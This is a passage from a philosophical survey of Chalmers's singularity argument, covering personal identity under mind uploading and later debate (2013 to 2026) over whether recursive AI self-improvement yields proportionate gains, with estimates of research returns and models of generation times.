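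One response is that a person survives as whatever later being is most closely connected to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave did not exist, which makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks the optimist would do better to treat the case as *fission*, in which one person splits into two. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that someone whose brain hemispheres were transplanted into two bodies could survive as both people without being identical to either, and that this kind of survival is what matters.

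In the second argument, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave*ₙ* is the result after *n* months. Replacing 1% of a brain doesn't seem to turn one person into another, so each Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*. It follows that Dave₁₀₀, who is entirely silicon, is Dave. If a critic says that some step kills him, that step can be divided into smaller ones until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron can be fatal. A critic could instead say that Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be gradually killing everyone.

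The small size of the steps isn't enough to support this argument. If surgeons replaced Dave's brain 1% at a time with the matching parts of a stranger's brain, each change would be just as small, but few people would say that Dave had survived. The silicon case is more convincing because each new part preserves what the old one did. Chalmers also argues, more persuasively, that if Dave stays awake and his consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, there is a single stream of consciousness throughout, which is very strong evidence that the same person survives.

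The two arguments are compatible so far, since one concerns copying and the other replacement, but they conflict once the replacement speeds up. If Dave survives a process lasting years, he should survive one lasting hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is not obvious why an instantaneous replacement should be different. A pessimist can answer that a person survives because of the intermediate stages, as a ship seems to when its planks are replaced one by one. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He was inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before undergoing it.

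### Jumping between places and splitting in two

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive either kind of uploading. Destructive uploading might move a person from a biological body in Australia to a computer in the United States without the person passing through any point in between, and they argued that objects do not move like this, at least if objects are substances. Chalmers gives Yale University as a counterexample. It moved to New Haven in the 1710s, and he imagines a decree moving it there instantly. Electronic databases also move by copying and deletion.

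These examples refute the claim that no object can jump, but they don't carry over easily to persons. A decree can move a university but not a cat, because a university's location depends partly on what people agree to count as its location. Chalmers considers whether persons might differ from universities in being fundamental entities, and replies that Corabi and Schneider meant their argument to work even if persons are not fundamental. But cats are not fundamental either, and they still have to cross the space between two places. If persons are organisms, they may have to do so too. If they are more like databases, they can jump, but a database can also exist in two places at once, which brings back the problem of BioDave and DigiDave.

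Corabi and Schneider thought that gradual uploading also involved a jump, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into being. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment. A working system exists throughout, at first 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and any change in the person's location happens one neuron at a time. The correction is fair, although each neuron's work may still jump from the skull to a distant computer. These jumps are much smaller, and anyone who accepts that people survive the replacement of small parts has little reason to worry about them.

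They also argued that if gradual uploading preserved continuity of consciousness, it could do so in two places at once. Chalmers doubts this because each new part has to work together with the rest of the brain. If engineers made two copies of the first 1%, one might be an idle backup outside the system, or both might drive the brain together as parts of one combined system. He grants that this combined system might eventually split in two, which would be fission, but says uploading adds no difficulties to those fission already raises.

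A simpler way to get two people is to copy Dave₁₀₀ once he is running on a computer. The two copies have equally good claims to be Dave. Chalmers can call this fission as well, but it makes fission much more important, because uploads might split every day and would have to settle questions nobody faces today, such as which copy owns the original's property.

Corabi and Schneider replied in 2014 that they were still pessimistic about both gradual and instantaneous uploading, arguing that the first raises the same issues as the second. Most philosophers who have an opinion seem to share their pessimism. When Bourget and Chalmers asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% of the roughly 1,000 who answered accepted or leaned toward the view that this is death, and 27.5% thought it was survival. Opinion was more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of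 new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. A likely explanation for the difference is that some philosophers doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious. The question did not separate gradual from instantaneous uploading, so the result doesn't show how many would reject gradual uploading, which Chalmers recommends.

### Continuity and the deflationary view

The philosopher Barry Dainton found a tension in Chalmers's position. Chalmers had said that continuity of consciousness is the best guide to personal identity, but he also had some sympathy for two views of survival. On the *further-fact view*, all the physical and mental facts can leave open whether a person survives. On the *deflationary view*, there are no deep facts about survival, only various relations between earlier and later selves. Dainton objected that if continuity of consciousness guarantees survival, there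 is no further fact to discover and nothing to deflate.

Chalmers answers that he had meant mental facts at particular times, which don't include whether a stream of consciousness continues from one time to the next. But in 2010 he had also thought that this continuity left no real open question about survival, a claim he now partly withdraws. Continuity could be the best available guide to survival and still be fallible, and it is not obviously inconceivable that one subject might replace another in the middle of an unbroken stream. This makes his position consistent but weakens his argument for gradual uploading, because an unbroken stream doesn't prove that Dave is still there if the stream can pass from one subject to another.

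Sleep raises another problem, because a dreamless night interrupts the stream of consciousness. Dainton answers that the person who wakes is the one who fell asleep if the evening's and morning's experiences would have belonged to one stream had the system stayed conscious all night. Chalmers suspects that staying conscious might itself affect who survives. Perhaps there is one subject if the stream continues through the night, but two if it is interrupted. He admits that he may be wrong and that Dainton has thought about this more than he has.

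On Dainton's account, people survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading, which doesn't preserve even the potential for a continuous stream of consciousness. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, also argues that it is rational to believe people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Chalmers is less sure that destructive uploading fails to preserve the person. He thinks that if there are deep facts about survival, philosophy and science may have a hard time finding out whether people survive it.

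Chalmers leans slightly toward the view that there are no deep facts about personal identity. Parfit held a moderate version of this deflationary view, on which psychological connections to a future self still give a person some reason to care about it. Chalmers thinks an extreme version is more consistent. He suggests that people care about memory and continuity because they take these as signs that the same self is still there, and if no such self exists, the reason for caring disappears. Special concern for one's own future would then be irrational, or at best a desire with no reason behind it, though he finds it impossible to abandon.

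The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2012), in *She Won't Be Me*, agrees that nobody survives even from one moment to the next, and finds the thought "liberating and thrilling". In her view, the present self will soon be gone, but its actions will affect many future selves, for better or worse. Chalmers agrees that there can be other reasons to care about future selves, such as wanting one's projects to succeed.

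On the extreme view, if people came to care about their uploaded selves as they now care about their biological ones, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. But the view achieves this by lowering the status of ordinary survival, and it gives nobody a reason to want to be uploaded. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* develops this difficulty for people who hope to live on as enhanced beings. They have to explain why surviving in that form should matter to them if they give up the intuitive view of identity, or how such survival is possible if they keep it. A third option is to want enhanced beings to exist for reasons unrelated to one's own survival. Blackmore could easily take that option, but it suits Chalmers less well, since he wrote in 2010 that he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life.

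## The proportionality thesis from 2013 to 2026

Chalmers was disappointed that his commentators had neglected the proportionality thesis, and most of the detailed work on it came after the symposium. In an early attempt, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the key issue was how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs. Chalmers had supported the thesis mainly by intuition, but Yudkowsky's approach gave people something they could try to measure.

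### Thorstad's case for slowing growth

Thorstad argued at length against the thesis in his critique of the singularity hypothesis, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that intelligence will then grow very fast for a very long time, which he thinks is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That puts the burden of proof on Chalmers, but it isn't itself a reason to think growth will slow, so Thorstad's case depends mostly on his other four reasons.

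One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they needed far more labor and money to do it because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better fisherman still faces the same pond, so handing the research to AI would not remove the problem.

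The chip figures are weaker evidence against the proportionality thesis than they seem. Chip capacity that doubles every two years for 43 years grows roughly three-million-fold. If research effort had to rise eighteenfold to sustain that growth, it had to rise by only about 14% with each doubling. If each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled research effort, as it might if the researchers were programs running on the chips, progress would have sped up.

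Thorstad can reply with another of his reasons, that more computing power doesn't bring a proportionate increase in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs.

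Whether progress in chess and Go is linear or exponential depends on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithmic. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and it is hard to say which better describes its skill. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't help Chalmers, because his thesis also requires a scale on which "proportionate" has a clear meaning.

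Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Chalmers counts resource limits as defeaters, though he thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. A shortage of energy or money could therefore make Thorstad right about the future without refuting Chalmers's argument. Severely diminishing returns to ideas would refute it, because they would make the proportionality thesis false.

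### Turing and the average human

Thorstad then raises two objections to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average human, in which a relatively small gap in design ability makes the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

He first objects that it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Skeptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later.

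His second charge is that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking only about design ability, since one version of his argument doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. But then Turing's machines would need to have had some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better than average at design, since his designs suggest he was far better.

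Both charges succeed. Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, but without the Turing example, his only remaining support is his expectation that a 10% gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs and so to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation, which is close to restating the thesis.

Thorstad is less convincing against Nick Bostrom, who defended a faster kind of explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in which case intelligence would double in 7.5 months and pass every finite level by 18 months. To support this, he assumed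 that design effort had stayed about constant while capacity doubled every 18 months, a pace that roughly matches the record of hardware and software.

Thorstad answers that the effort spent on improving chips rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance was increasing. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Annual gains in capacity grew about three-million-fold while effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. This supports Bostrom's assumption fairly well for hardware, though Thorstad also makes the better point that hardware capacity is not intelligence.

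### Measuring the returns to research

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and almost as worrying for AI safety. They also use a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning to argue that the strong version's assumptions about growth are plausible. This second argument matters more for Chalmers, because his conclusion requires enough growth to reach AI++.

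The central quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the computing power. Davidson and Daniel Eth explain why *r* matters with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second and third doublings instead take three papers and four and a half papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. In theory, if this second pattern continued,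 infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

More generally, suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that research input per month grows in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, then when *r* is 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. When *r* is 0.5, the second and third doublings take 24 and 48 months, and a 128-fold improvement takes 127 years.

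Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only one month, because a huge number of AI researchers start work at once. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year, and a 128-fold improvement takes about 20 months. Chalmers allows decades for each step, so the initial speed may matter as much to his argument as whether *r* is above 1.

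Most published estimates of *r* for software come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Their results for five areas of software are below, next to the simpler estimates they get by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input.

| Area | *r* from a fitted model | *r* from simple division |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
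| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |
| Computer chess | 0.825 (standard error 0.15) | about 2.4 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which is why defenders of an intelligence explosion find them encouraging, but the whole interval lies above 1 only for SAT solvers. For every area except chess, Erdil and colleagues had one figure for the growth of efficiency, and they measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on it. For chess, they had 255 measurements of a program's strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. The central estimate for chess, the area with the best data, is below 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. Simple division gives an estimate for chess almost three times as high.

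Language models are more likely than computer vision models to automate AI research. Forethought estimates that their efficiency doubles about every six months and cites preliminary analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that *r* is at least as high for them as for computer vision. But human researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments during these years, which a count of researchers leaves out. If the extra experiments produced some of the progress, *r* would be lower for AI systems doing research on fixed hardware. Forethought acknowledges that limited computing power and long training runs would slow an explosion, but thinks more efficient software would also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training.

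On this evidence, *r* may be above 1, but we can't be confident that it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly concludes that the evidence is mixed but that returns could plausibly be high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. Their estimate depends on *r*, how much automation initially speeds up research, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency.

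### Research input and generations

Even a precise value of *r* would not settle whether the proportionality thesis is true, because *r* describes growth per unit of research, while Chalmers's thesis is about gains per generation. If *r* is 0.5 and each doubling counts as a generation, every generation is twice as good as the one before but takes twice as long to arrive. The gains are proportionate, so the thesis holds, but the claim that AI++ will follow "soon after" fails.

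If each generation lasts exactly a year instead, efficiency in the same case goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gains of 100%, 50%, 33% and 25% are no longer proportionate. Efficiency still grows without limit, unlike in Chalmers's own example, where the gains halve. It would reach 100 times its starting level after 99 years. Chalmers never says how long a generation lasts, so whether the same progress satisfies his thesis depends on the length chosen.

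The models also assume what Chalmers needed to prove, that gains in efficiency won't stall. As long as *r* stays constant and above zero, efficiency eventually passes every level, however slowly. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in such models, and that this is a by-product of the simple equation they use. Estimates of *r* therefore can't rule out a series of gains that stalls just above human level. They describe returns over the range that researchers have already covered, and Thorstad could object, as he did to the Turing comparison, that returns may fall later.

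Ord focuses on how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes, which he calls the *generation time*. Many models treat improvement as continuous, which lets growth reach infinity in a finite time. In reality, each improvement takes time to make before it can help with the next one. Ord proves that if the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, no matter how large each improvement is. If generation times shrank fast enough, say from half a year to a quarter to an eighth and so on, even a small fixed improvement in each generation would produce infinite growth in a finite time.

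Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink toward zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the main training process of a language model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the system, and improving them would soon stop yielding gains. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a fast exponential once generation times stopped falling, and then level off.

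This is a problem for anyone who expects a literal singularity, but not for Chalmers, who needs only a hundredfold increase. Even if every generation took at least a month, the 49 generations in the 10% example could be over in about four years. Ord's result does suggest that measuring how long each generation takes would be a better way to test the claim that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report these times.

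### What the measurements leave out

Most of this work measures efficiency, and greater efficiency means more AI labor from the same hardware. Ord therefore says that these models describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and that modeling an explosion of intelligence itself remains an important gap. A million copies of an AI system with the ability of a good human researcher would do a great deal of research, but none of them would be AI+. This scenario is closer to Chalmers's fallback argument from speed and numbers than to his main argument. Ord adds that the models may set a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

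Direct measures of ability have a different weakness. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks tested, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Chalmers would call that a correlation obstacle, since one ability would have exploded without increasing the others.

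A rising time horizon also doesn't show why it is rising. Companies have been spending more on computing power and research, so models could improve quickly even if each one contributed little to the next. To test proportionality, researchers would need to know how much better a model is than its predecessor at AI research, and how much of the next model's improvement comes from that difference. Even those findings would cover only the models built so far. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity in a finite time, although it looks as though it is heading there.

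### Machine learning and Chalmers's dates

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He believed the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. By 2025, according to Forethought, many researchers expected AI that could do all of AI research within years or decades. Chalmers's doubt about human-level AI by 2040 now looks too cautious, but his argument allowed for centuries, so faster progress doesn't count against it.

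The progress has come from machine learning, which Chalmers listed as one possible route, and not from brain emulation, his chief support for the first premise. This strengthens his case for the second premise, because machine learning is more clearly extendible than emulation. AI systems have also begun to help improve AI, the process his third premise describes. Ord's examples include finding better ways to train neural networks, discovering a faster way to multiply matrices, writing code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. Chalmers's critics in 2012 had little evidence either way about whether AI could contribute to its own improvement. These examples show that it can, but not that its contribution grows in proportion from one generation to the next.

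People may also decide to slow progress down. Ord lists possible restrictions, including limits on how much capabilities may increase each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. Forethought suggests that people might tighten such rules when progress seems too fast and loosen them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. In Chalmers's terms, these restrictions would be motivational defeaters. A pause of a few months would make little difference to his argument, which allows decades for each step, but holding growth to a fixed monthly rate could determine how long people had to study each generation before the next arrived.
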